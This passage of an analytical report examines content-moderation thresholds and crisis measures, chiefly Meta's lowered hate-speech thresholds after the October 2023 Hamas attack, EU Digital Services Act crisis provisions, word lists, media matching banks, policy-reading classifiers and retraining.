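| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
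| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also reported a rise in the second quarter of 2025 and attributed it to its changes to reduce mistakes. Meta therefore accepts that fewer wrongful removals led to more missed harm in this category. Prevalence roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026, but the size of this effect is unknown because part of the increase came from labelling and part from events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports, which makes the last figure harder to compare with the others.

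Meta reported little change for most other violations. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which the company attributed to a spike in March. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* accused Meta of spinning the results as a victory. Stable prevalence is also limited evidence for hate speech, because Meta changed its hate speech rule at the same time, and posts the new rule allows no longer count as violations, however many people see them.

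Removals fell but did not stop. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. EFF welcomed the prospect of fewer automated mistakes and hoped that Meta would apply the change everywhere, not only to prominent American political topics. The published figures can't show whether it did, because the early results cover only the United States and the later ones are global averages. They also can't isolate the effect of the higher thresholds, because Meta changed its rules, detection systems and review process in the same period.

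### Whether one cost ratio can serve every topic, region and language

An example shows the harm from using a single ratio for both topics. Suppose that for war footage, a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, while for calls to attack people, a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal. Each topic has 1,000 posts scored 0.3 and 1,000 scored 0.7, and the less harmful error in each topic counts as 1 unit of harm.

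| | Separate thresholds (0.8 and 0.2) | One threshold (0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| War footage | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Calls to attack people | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Total expected cost | 2,000 | 3,000 |

With a single threshold, the platform removes too much footage and leaves up too many calls to violence. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes moderation systems with a separate threshold for each policy. It also distinguishes posts that users have reported, which are more likely to be harmful, from the much larger stream of new posts.

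The best model can depend on how bad each error is and how many posts are harmful. In Hu's tests, Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 27.2% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. If half of reported posts are harmful and a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, Gemma causes less expected harm. If only 1% of posts are harmful, GPT-4.1-mini causes less expected harm unless a miss is more than about 122 times as bad.

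The ratio for each region should depend on the harm that errors do there. A false rumour about a minority is more dangerous where armed groups are already attacking that minority, and removing a video does more harm where foreign reporters can't enter. Douek makes a similar case for adapting rules to local context. But separate ratios let a company give less weight to speech in places where it earns little money or where a government is pressing for removals. Publishing the reasons for each ratio would make that easier to challenge. Some companies let others set the threshold. According to Douek, Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, let each customer set the matching threshold in its tool for finding images of child sexual abuse.

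Language alone is a poor reason to weigh the two errors differently, since an Arabic speaker's post is worth as much as an English speaker's. But using the same threshold for both languages can have that effect if the classifier is worse in one of them. Suppose 80% of English posts scored 0.8 are harmful, but only 50% of posts with that score in a dialect of Arabic. With a threshold of 0.8, the company acts as if a wrongful removal were four times as bad as a miss in English, but only equally bad in the dialect. To apply the same ratio to both, it has to calibrate the scores separately for each. Even then, it may miss more harm in the dialect if the classifier gives few of the harmful posts there a high score.

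The threshold for one language can also affect other languages through shared reviewers. *QUEST* (2021), a system for simulating moderation queues, starts from the fact that using reviewers well depends on the thresholds for all markets and queues together. If a company lowers the review threshold for one country, posts from another may wait longer when the same people check both.

Separate calibration also takes many labels. Ten rules in 20 languages make 200 combinations. At 400 labels each, that is 80,000 labels, or more than 1,300 hours of work at a minute per post. A company can't do this much labeling on the first day of a war, but it can set the cost ratios by topic in advance, calibrate the languages and rules most at risk, and send more posts to reviewers where it has too few labels to trust the scores.

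## Lowering and restoring thresholds during a crisis

Platforms rarely publish their thresholds, but some of Meta's became public in October 2023, two weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel. Journalists and the Oversight Board have documented much of what Meta changed and for whom, though not when the changes ended.

### The first two weeks

The attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October and took roughly 240 hostages. Israel's military campaign in Gaza had killed more than 18,000 people by mid-December. Meta immediately designated the attack a terrorist event. Under its rules, it then removed praise of the attack, the attackers' own footage, and other people's images of victims at the moment of the attack.

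Meanwhile, abusive comments surged on Instagram. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its systems were 80% certain. Managers lowered this threshold to 40% "over a swath of the Middle East", then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. A December 2023 letter to Meta from the office of US Senator Elizabeth Warren cites these figures from the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023). Ynetnews' summary of the article, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, reports that the 40% threshold worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but that violent content kept coming from the Palestinian territories.

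Meta also changed some settings that don't depend on a classifier. Facebook stopped displaying the first comments under posts in the feed, according to Fortune (2023), and limited by default who could comment on posts from the region. Neither change requires judging individual comments, so misread dialect can't cause errors, but both make harmless comments less visible too.

For posts, Meta lowered the thresholds for automatic removal under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. According to the Oversight Board, the change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board did not publish the values of these thresholds, so the figures of 80%, 40% and 25% apply only to hiding comments.

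In the first three days, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items, according to UPI (2023). In January 2024 it told Warren that the total for the first nine days was more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic. If both counts cover the same kinds of content, the daily average was about 265,000 in the first three days and 234,000 in the next six. The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024) notes that Meta declined to separate the two languages, so it's impossible to tell from the total whether Meta treated them differently. The total also combines removals with warning screens, which are much milder.

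### What the lower thresholds implied

If scores are calibrated, setting the threshold at *t* implies that missing a harmful comment is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as wrongly hiding a harmless one.

| Required certainty | Implied cost of a miss, relative to a wrongly hidden comment |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 3 |

On this reading, Meta gave a miss twelve times as much weight at 25% as at 80%. But a given score may have meant something different after the attack. A score of 0.40 means odds of 2 to 3 that a comment is hateful. If those odds had risen sixfold since Meta calibrated the classifier, the correct odds would be 4 to 1, or 80%, and Meta would have been weighing the two errors as before. For a score of 0.25, the odds would have to have risen twelvefold for the same to be true.

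Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments, but it is unclear whether this means all comments or only violent ones. If only violent comments increased, a score of 0.40 would have meant a true probability of about 77% to 87%, and Meta could have lowered the threshold the first time without changing how it weighed misses against false alarms. If harmless comments increased just as fast, the base rate stayed the same, and Meta gave misses six times as much weight as before.

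The scores were also less reliable in some languages. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic, so the true ratio for comments in that dialect could be higher or lower than the one in the table.

The ratio also does not apply to posts, because wrongly deleting a video does more damage than wrongly hiding a comment, which readers can still open with a click.

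### An unused classifier and a faulty translation

The 2021 review found that Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. Meta (2023) listed the recommendation to build one as complete in September 2023. A month later, the company acknowledged internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because the classifier had too little data to work properly. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) quotes the Journal's account of this.

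Cutting the threshold to 40% in Israel had no effect on Hebrew comments because the Hebrew classifier wasn't running. Any improvement there must have come from catching comments in other languages, from other tools or from a change in what people wrote. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, told The Intercept that it had received hundreds of reports of Hebrew incitement that was still online. These reports don't show what share of harmful content was missed, but they are what one would expect without a working classifier.

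Instagram's automatic translation also had a fault that involved no threshold. It translated some profiles containing the word "Palestinian", a flag emoji and the Arabic for "praise be to God" as "Palestinian terrorists". Meta apologised for the error. The Verge's *Meta’s moderators can’t agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023) quotes the Journal's report that Meta treated this as an urgent incident and traced it to the translation model hallucinating, or making up text.

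The Intercept also found that Instagram had hidden comments that were only emojis, including one of three Palestinian flags. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company hid the flag in "offensive" contexts that broke its existing rules, and that it had no separate standard for it. A low threshold makes such mistakes more likely, but without the comments' scores, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the old threshold would have left them visible.

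### The hospital and hostage videos

A user posted the Al-Shifa Hospital video in the second week of November, about a month into the emergency measures. Meta removed it and rejected the user's appeal without human review. The Oversight Board suggests in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision that the lower threshold may have made the error more likely. But Meta rejected the appeal because its classifiers showed high confidence, so the video might have scored above the old threshold too. Meta's systems also appeared unable to put a warning screen on graphic footage whose caption condemned the violence, which restoring the threshold would not have fixed.

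The Board distinguished between the two periods. In early October, attackers were using social media to broadcast their atrocities. By November, few journalists could work in Gaza and the internet was often down, so residents' videos had become an important source of information. The original reason for removing more footage did not apply to the hospital video, even though the war continued.

The hostage video showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. A user posted it about a week after the attack to raise awareness of what had happened. Meta had added a copy to a media matching bank, so its systems removed the post. At first, Meta banned all such footage to protect the hostages' dignity and keep people from using it to celebrate Hamas. Then the hostages' families began sharing the videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and the Israeli government and news organisations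 used them to counter denials of the attack. Meta told the Board that it later changed the rule.

| Date in 2023 | Rule on videos of the kidnappings |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Meta bans them, whatever the purpose |
| About 20 October | Accounts on Meta's cross-check lists may post them behind a warning screen to inform or condemn |
| 16 November | All accounts may do so, but only in new posts |
| 5 December | Meta announces the exception publicly |

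The Board accepted both the original ban and the exception, but found that Meta took too long to extend the exception to everyone and to announce it. Meta said it started with cross-check accounts because it had limited capacity for human review. The Board accepted the idea of a staged rollout but objected to using cross-check for it. Meta had described that programme as a way to prevent mistakes, but was now using it to give selected users a more permissive rule. The exception also left earlier removals in place. Meta restored this user's October post only after the Board had selected the case.

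Media matching removes every copy of a video, and each removal normally adds a strike to the account that posted it, so users can quickly accumulate penalties. Meta withheld strikes for these automatic matches. The Board does not mention a similar waiver for posts that classifiers removed, although lower thresholds cause classifiers to remove more posts by mistake.

Meta called the lower thresholds temporary, but as of 11 December, 65 days after the attack, it had not returned them to their earlier levels. Meta said it would publish no further updates on the hostage case because the Board had made no new recommendations in it. Meta also did not mention restoring the thresholds in its later reports on the 2021 review, in September 2024 and December 2025. The general increase in Meta's thresholds in January 2025 may have ended the emergency levels, but this is unconfirmed.

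### Human Rights Watch's cases

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked the public in English, Arabic and Hebrew for evidence of any kind of online censorship of content about Israel and Palestine. For *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), it reviewed 1,285 reports received by 28 November, using screenshots, Meta's notices and public information. It excluded cases with too little evidence and screened for posts that could count as incitement, which left 1,050 cases of wrongful removal or other suppression on Facebook and Instagram. The content peacefully supported Palestinians in 1,049 of these cases and supported Israel in one.

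Some of the removals were clearly errors, judging by their descriptions. Meta removed images of dead, fully clothed Palestinians under its nudity rule, and removed neutral mentions of Hamas in hundreds of cases. In more than 300 cases users could not appeal because the appeal button was missing or disabled, or did nothing. Several hundred people also said that Meta had secretly reduced their reach. Some pointed to sharp drops in their view counts, but many were guessing. On 18 October Meta said that it had fixed a bug that reduced the reach of some Instagram stories, and that the bug had affected accounts equally around the world. Human Rights Watch received further complaints after that date.

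The ratio of 1,049 to one does not measure bias in Meta's systems, because people chose whether to respond, and supporters of Israel may have been less likely to hear about the request or to trust Human Rights Watch. The organisation warns that its sample may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship, but still calls the censorship "systemic and global". The cases show the same mistakes recurring across more than 60 countries, but not how common those mistakes were.

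Lower thresholds can't explain many of these cases, so restoring the thresholds would not have fixed those errors. Meta lowered its removal thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza under four rules, but the cases came from all over the world, and Meta cited its spam rule most often.

### Meta's defence

Meta had good reasons to act quickly. In the first week, armed groups were broadcasting videos of hostages, and many people feared that footage of torture or executions would follow. The Board found that banning all such videos was necessary and proportionate at that point. Reviewers could not keep up, so more threats and abuse would have stayed online if Meta had kept the thresholds unchanged. Meta also withheld some strikes, limited the measures to one conflict and allowed a few exceptions for content in the public interest.

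Meta's explanation makes the 25% threshold easier to defend. According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, and that Meta therefore needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere in the region. A hypothetical example with 100,000 comments from each of two places shows the reasoning.

| | Place A, 40% | Place B, 40% | Place B, 25% |
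|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful comments | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hateful comments left visible | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless comments hidden | 1,960 | 1,920 | 5,760 |

With the same threshold in both places, people see twice as much hate from Place B. Lowering the threshold there equalises the visible hate but hides three times as many harmless comments. Meta's Muslim employees objected to this kind of unequal treatment, and one wrote that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed". When one place produces more hate and the classifier is equally accurate in both, no pair of thresholds can equalise both the visible hate and the harmless comments hidden, so Meta had to choose. Protecting the people who would otherwise read the abuse is defensible.

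Whether it was the right choice depends on how many harmless comments Meta hid. The company had said in September 2023 that it closely monitors both wrongful removals and missed harm in a crisis, so it may have the figures, but it did not give them to Warren. The defence also weakens over time, because the chaos of the first week can't by itself justify keeping the same thresholds in December.

Meta later improved some of the systems behind these errors. Meta (2024) reports that the company increased its moderation resources for Hebrew after the attack. In November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic content to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect, according to Meta (2025). The company expects this to reduce errors and help with surges, but it has not reported a measured effect.

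### A procedure for temporary thresholds

In March 2024, Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders asked Meta to list every threshold change it had made for a country or occupied territory in the previous five years. They requested the place, dates, language, reason, new level and number of posts affected for each change (Office of Elizabeth Warren, 2024). A company that records these details when it makes a change can answer such questions and know what it has to restore. The following entry is invented.

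| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approval | The head of hate-speech enforcement and one manager outside the crisis team |
| Rule and action | Hate speech, hiding comments only |
| Language and place | Burmese comments posted from Myanmar |
| Threshold | From 0.80 to 0.50 |
| Evidence | 260 of 400 labelled comments scored 0.50–0.80 were hateful |
| Expiry | After seven days the threshold returns to 0.80 |
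| Penalties | No strikes for comments scored below 0.80 |
| Records | Each comment with its score, classifier version and date |
| Early restoration | Fewer than 1,500 comments a day above 0.80 for three days, or too many errors in a new sample |

**Approval.** The person who approves a threshold change should not be the only one who judges whether it worked. Meta has a similar control for its list of blocked words, though one threshold can affect far more posts than one blocked word. After someone at an outside contractor mistakenly added #AlAqsa to the list in 2021, Meta required its own expert teams to approve additions. As of September 2023, it knew of no comparable error since.

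Lowering a threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 affects only the comments that score in between, so the company should label those first. In the example, 65% of them are hateful, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 70%. If the company considers hiding a non-hateful comment as bad as leaving a hateful one up, hiding these comments does more good than harm on average. It should also check the comments just above 0.50 separately, because only 40% of those might be hateful, in which case the threshold should be higher.

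When a company lowers its threshold, most of the additional comments it hides can be harmless even if precision across all hidden comments stays fairly high. Suppose 20,000 comments score above 0.80 and 80% of them are hateful, while a lower threshold adds 5,000 comments of which only 25% are. Overall precision falls from 80% to 69%, which may look acceptable, but the company hides three more harmless comments for every additional hateful one.

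Without an expiry date, an emergency threshold stays in place until someone decides to end it, and people busy with a war may not get round to that. With a seven-day limit, they have to justify each extension with a new sample. If Meta had approved its thresholds for seven days at a time from 7 October, it would have had to renew them nine times by 11 December.

Strikes from wrongful removals add up for people who post often. Meta restricts Facebook accounts from the seventh strike. Someone who documents a war with ten harmless posts a day would reach seven strikes in about 35 days at a false-positive rate of 2%, but in about 12 days at 6%. Waiving strikes for posts that score between the old and new thresholds protects this person and still lets the company penalise posts it would have removed anyway.

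**Removed evidence.** Meta told the Board that it keeps all rule-breaking content for one year. By September 2024, it had also set up a process for international courts and similar bodies to request that it keep relevant data longer. But investigators can only ask for material they know about, and they may learn of a video more than a year after its removal. The Board wants Meta to identify possible evidence of war crimes itself and preserve it longer. If Meta also kept the score and classifier version with each item, auditors could work out which removals the lower threshold caused.

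An action plan from the National Democratic Institute (NDI) lists defining criteria for de-escalation among the steps for platforms to take after a crisis. But a company that temporarily lowers a threshold needs such criteria from the start, because they determine when to restore it. The number of hidden comments is a poor criterion because lowering the threshold increases it. The number of comments that score above the old threshold is better, since moving the threshold does not directly change it. This count misses threats in new slang that the classifier scores too low, so the company also needs labelled samples. It can restore the threshold early if reviewers can check the middle range of scores themselves, because the lower threshold was partly a substitute for their review.

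The company can restore the threshold in steps, for example from 0.50 to 0.65 and then to 0.80, and label a sample of what becomes visible after each step. It should then find the items it acted on only because of the emergency threshold and restore or review them. Otherwise the wrongful removals remain after the threshold returns to normal, as they did when Meta limited its hostage exception to new posts.

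### Meta's protocol and EU law

Meta has had a Crisis Policy Protocol since 2022. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) describes it as an internal framework, developed with help from more than 50 outside experts, for assessing risks and responding consistently but flexibly. Meta declined to publish it as a separate policy, saying that it guides the use of other policies and does not tell users what they may post. That distinction is reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether Meta followed a protocol whose conditions are secret. In the hostage case, the Board could not tell whether the exception came from the protocol or staff had improvised it.

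The EU's Digital Services Act has two crisis provisions. Article 36, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, lets the European Commission require very large platforms and search engines to assess how they contribute to a serious threat to public security or health in the EU, and to prevent or limit that contribution. Article 48 covers voluntary protocols that the Commission draws up with platforms in advance.

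| | Meta's protocol, as published | Article 36 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who activates it | Not stated | The Commission, on the recommendation of the European Board for Digital Services | Each protocol must set a procedure |
| Time limit | Not stated | Three months, with an extension of up to three more | Each protocol must set a procedure |
| Choice of thresholds | Not stated | Left to the platform | Not specified |
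| Public record | Not stated | The Commission publishes its decision | A report on the measures, their duration and their results |

Both EU provisions have stronger requirements for time limits and public records than Meta's published protocol. But Article 36 regulates the Commission's intervention, and a platform can lower its thresholds on its own initiative without a Commission decision. Even if it had applied, Article 36 would not have ended Meta's 2023 measures by 11 December, because 65 days is within its three-month limit.

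Article 15 also applies to ordinary moderation and requires platforms to report regularly on their use of automation, including indicators of accuracy and possible error rates. Very large platforms report every six months and break accuracy down by official EU language, which leaves out Arabic and Hebrew. A six-month average can also hide a brief rise in errors during a crisis. If the number of removals per week stays constant, and 10% are wrong for 24 weeks and 40% for two weeks, the average is about 12%.

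The Act also gives users in the EU a right to challenge moderation decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. But more than 300 of the users in Human Rights Watch's cases could not submit an appeal. The European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta had agreed to make its complaint system easier for EU users to find and use.

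Lawmakers added Article 36 in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* calls the addition hasty and reports that it caused a stir among civil society groups. The European Commission could not have used the article in October 2023, because the board that must recommend its use did not start work until February 2024. Instead, the Commission sent Meta and TikTok formal requests for information. It also issued *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425* on coordinating responses to illegal content, and the recommendation mentions both Ukraine and the Hamas attack.

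In November 2025 the Commission was still preparing an incidents and crisis protocol with the board, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This suggests that no general protocol under Article 48 was in force then. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has ever adopted a decision under Article 36.

Meta activated its own protocol for Israel and Iran in June 2025 but told the Oversight Board, in the case of the fake Haifa video, that it had kept its existing models and thresholds. It is not publicly known whether Meta changed any thresholds in the conflicts of 2026. After the killings in Iran in January 2026, the Board did not identify which system had removed the videos from Tehran and Mashhad, so a lower threshold is possible but unproven.

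## Updating the rules and the classifier while the event continues

Lowering the threshold doesn't help with a threat in new slang that the classifier scores at 0.02. To catch it, the company has to change the system itself, and the quickest changes tend to be the crudest. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Change | Time | What it can fix | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Minutes | A new slur or code word | Posts that use the word harmlessly |
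| Media matching bank | Minutes to hours | Copies of a known image or video | Every copy of a harmless image, if the entry is wrong |
| Policy text that a model reads | Hours | A changed rule or a new exception | Decisions under rules that did not change |
| Light retraining | Days | New patterns, once people have labelled examples | Accuracy on older material |
| Full retraining | Weeks or months | Many kinds of error at once | Anything the old version did well |

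A company can use several of these methods in turn. It might block copies of an execution video within the hour, rewrite the rule that evening and retrain the classifier the following week. It can then delete the temporary entries.

### Word lists

A moderator can add a slur to a list as soon as someone notices it, but the list will also match harmless uses of the word. The Oversight Board notes that people use watermelon emojis to refer to Palestine without triggering automated systems. Blocking the emoji would remove political speech and unrelated posts such as recipes. Hostile users can exploit this weakness. In 2016, users of the forum 4chan began replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, such as "Google" and "Skype", which no platform could sensibly block.

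Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, partly automated the search for new terms. They started with 749 abusive English words from public lists and computed an embedding for each word in their collection of tweets. Words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings, so a new slur's embedding should be similar to those of older slurs. A word became a candidate if its cosine similarity to a listed word was at least 0.75 (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated). People then checked the candidates and rejected 36% of them. The longest version of the new list had 1,433 words.

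The manual checks matter because one bad entry can lead the method to suggest more. A public list of slurs included "India", which would have led the method to suggest the names of other countries, so Ali and colleagues removed such words before they began. During a war, the names of towns and ethnic groups could cause the same problem.

With the longer list, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) caught 93% of hateful posts, up from 74%, and wrongly flagged 16% of normal posts, down from 38%. A second type of classifier wrongly flagged 8% of normal posts, down from 35%, but it also caught fewer hateful posts, 70% instead of 77%. The paper gives the random forest's overall accuracy as 79% with the old list and 85% with the new one. The 79% can't be right, because overall accuracy must lie between the accuracy on hateful posts (74%) and the accuracy on normal posts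 (62%). The size of the gain is therefore uncertain.

These classifiers used the list as one of their inputs and learned how much each word mattered. A filter that blocks every post containing a listed word can't do that, so it may not improve as much. The test posts date from 2016 and 2017 and don't follow a sudden event. A word coined this morning may appear in too few posts to have a reliable embedding.

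The researchers also combined the new list with a language model and compared the result with an existing moderation service on 76,378 tweets from 2021 and 2022. Both systems flagged 598 tweets. The new system alone flagged another 65, many containing newer terms, and the existing service alone flagged another 80. One of those 80 contained the insults "xenophobes and halfwits", which were not on the list. An updated list is therefore better as an addition to a classifier than as a replacement.

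Before adding a word to the list, a moderator can label 100 recent posts that contain it. Automatic removal may be reasonable if 95 are harmful, but if only 40 are, matching posts should just be sent to reviewers. Each entry also needs an expiry date, since the word may soon spread to news reports and jokes.

### Media matching banks

A bank is the best tool for a video that thousands of people keep uploading, because one decision covers every copy, though this also means that a mistake affects them all. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a bank can also scan posts already on the platform, so an entry made today can remove a post from last year.

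The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how this happened. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon, based on the national police crest, of three officers beating someone on the ground. A reviewer later mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, and in January 2022 Meta's systems removed it, along with identical images that other people had posted. Users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 210 (98%).

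Meta had safeguards against this kind of mistake. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered the bank, so if they followed the procedure, both made the same error. The successful appeals also triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the posts and cancelled the penalties. It did not let the Board publish the total number of removals, so the 215 appeals show that the entry was wrong but not how many people it affected.

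Each of the 210 successful appeals corrected one post but left the bank entry in place. In its reply to the Board, Meta described an "appeals circuit breaker", used by some of its teams, that pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if they are a large enough share of the total. With a limit of ten successful appeals and a success rate of at least 80%, the breaker would probably have paused the cartoon's entry after ten or eleven decisions. During the pause, the system can send matches to reviewers, so that copies of a real execution video don't spread unchecked.

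Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of harmless images so that its systems don't remove the same image again. For some established banks, its teams take up to 48 hours to remove entries that draw many appeals. That is slow for footage of an attack, and in an emergency a company could set a limit of an hour or two. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one part of its system would be misleading.

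Meta takes part in a shared database of terrorist content, as the digital-rights group CDT (2022) pointed out in its comment on the case, so a mistake could spread to other companies.

### Rewriting the policy text

A conventional classifier needs new labels and more training whenever a rule changes. Some newer models instead read the rule each time they judge a post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a written policy and a text and return a verdict with their reasoning. If health authorities withdraw a piece of advice, a platform using such a model can delete its rule against posts that contradict that advice the same afternoon. OpenAI uses a similar model internally. It often launches a new product under strict rules and then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

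However, a model may not follow the new text, and may keep enforcing a rule that the company has deleted. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave models lists of rules, along with conversations that broke some of them. They then deleted only the broken rules, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell by 7.4 percentage points when the researchers reordered the rules.

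An edit can also change decisions it should not affect. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied models that judge whether an AI agent broke a safety policy. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning and measured

excess changes = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change when the same prompt runs again.

The excess reached 9.1 percentage points. For three of the four main models, moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front was the most disruptive edit. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess. The models did respond to real changes in the policy. When the researchers replaced a strict version with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all towards "safe".

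Even the format of the answer can change a classifier's error rates. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma-2-9B's false-positive rate on one test fell from 26% to 4%, and the share of harm it missed rose from 6% to 46%.

Emergency rules often have exceptions, such as a ban on graphic footage that allows it in news reports. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such rules. Each model had to identify exactly which rules a conversation broke, usually about six. The hardest version used a policy written with invented concepts that the models could not have seen in training.

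| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

This test is severe because one wrong rule out of six counts as a failure, whereas a platform may only need to know whether a post breaks any rule. A possible practical remedy is to ask about one rule at a time, which greatly helped the smaller model once the rules had exceptions, although the researchers had also arranged the relevant text for each question. The average policy with exceptions had about 29 rules, so this method requires about 29 checks per conversation.

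More detailed rules can also reduce wrongful flags. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models different amounts of the policy of Bluesky, a social network. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought it closer to the human rate. Yet 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same across versions of the policy. For example, if a model flags 8% of posts under a short rule and 4% under a detailed one, half the flags have gone, but 96% of verdicts can be unchanged. A company that edits its policy should therefore examine the verdicts that changed rather than rely on a high rate of agreement.

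Rule-reading models are also slow and need a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses small classifiers to limit what its internal model examines, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of the computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right about every policy at once for 46.3% of test items, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

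A company can also edit past decisions instead of the rule. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that compares each post with a library of 40,000 labelled cases. It finds the 16 most similar cases and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. When the policy changes, people relabel the cases without changing the model. A post with no close match goes to a reviewer. That is a sensible default for a new event, but it could send reviewers thousands of posts on the first day.

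### Retraining

Light retraining changes a small part of the classifier. *DriftGuard* uses a common method called LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices and the final layer that produces the verdict. *DriftGuard* starts an update when any of five monitors passes its limit:

- The text monitor compares short sequences of characters in new and old comments.
- The identity monitor tracks attacks on groups, such as religious or ethnic groups.
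- The uncertainty monitor rises when more scores fall near the middle of the range.
- The toxic-risk monitor tracks the average score and the share of comments flagged.
- The missed-harm monitor tracks the share of comments that are toxic but not flagged.

On later comments from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments, the text monitor reached 0.08, below its limit of 0.30, but the identity and missed-harm monitors exceeded their limits. A company that monitored only the overall language would have missed the change.

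Each update used 800 examples. The target mix was 35% toxic comments that the classifier was likely to miss, 25% likely misses that attacked identity groups, 25% harmless comments that it was likely to flag, and 15% uncertain cases. The harmless comments were meant to keep the classifier from flagging more of everything. The researchers also tested the method on DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

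| | Civil Comments, before | Civil Comments, after | DynaHate, before | DynaHate, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 84.5% | 87.8% | 71.1% | 85.2% |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 21.5% | 21.1% | 63% | 71% |

The paper does not give the second row, but it follows from the published figures:

false-positive rate = (1 − accuracy − share of all comments missed) / share of comments that are harmless.

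The update improved results slightly on Civil Comments, catching more harmful comments without flagging more harmless ones. On DynaHate, it caught far more harmful comments but also flagged about seven in ten harmless ones, too many for any platform to use it for automatic removal.

Much of the DynaHate gain may come from the threshold. The researchers set thresholds to reach 85% recall where possible, using old data for the original classifier and new data for the updated one, so the updated classifier's 85.2% recall is close to the target. Resetting the original classifier's threshold on the new data would have made the comparison fairer. An update with 800 random examples, half of them toxic, raised recall to 81.7%, so the special mix accounts for only about a quarter of the gain.

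Every comment in the experiments already had a label, which may not be the case in a live crisis. Without labels, someone first has to find the toxic comments that the classifier misses. At the rate of missed harm in the earlier emergency example, finding as many misses as in DriftGuard's largest group (280) would require labeling about 104,000 randomly chosen comments. Sampling only comments that score just below the threshold would reduce this to about 5,600, but it would leave out new slang with very low scores. The researchers suggest using delayed reviews and disagreement between models when labels are scarce, but they did not test this in live moderation.

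Light retraining can also make a classifier worse on older material. The published results cover only the new comments, so they don't show whether this happened. Mixing in examples from before the event reduces the risk.

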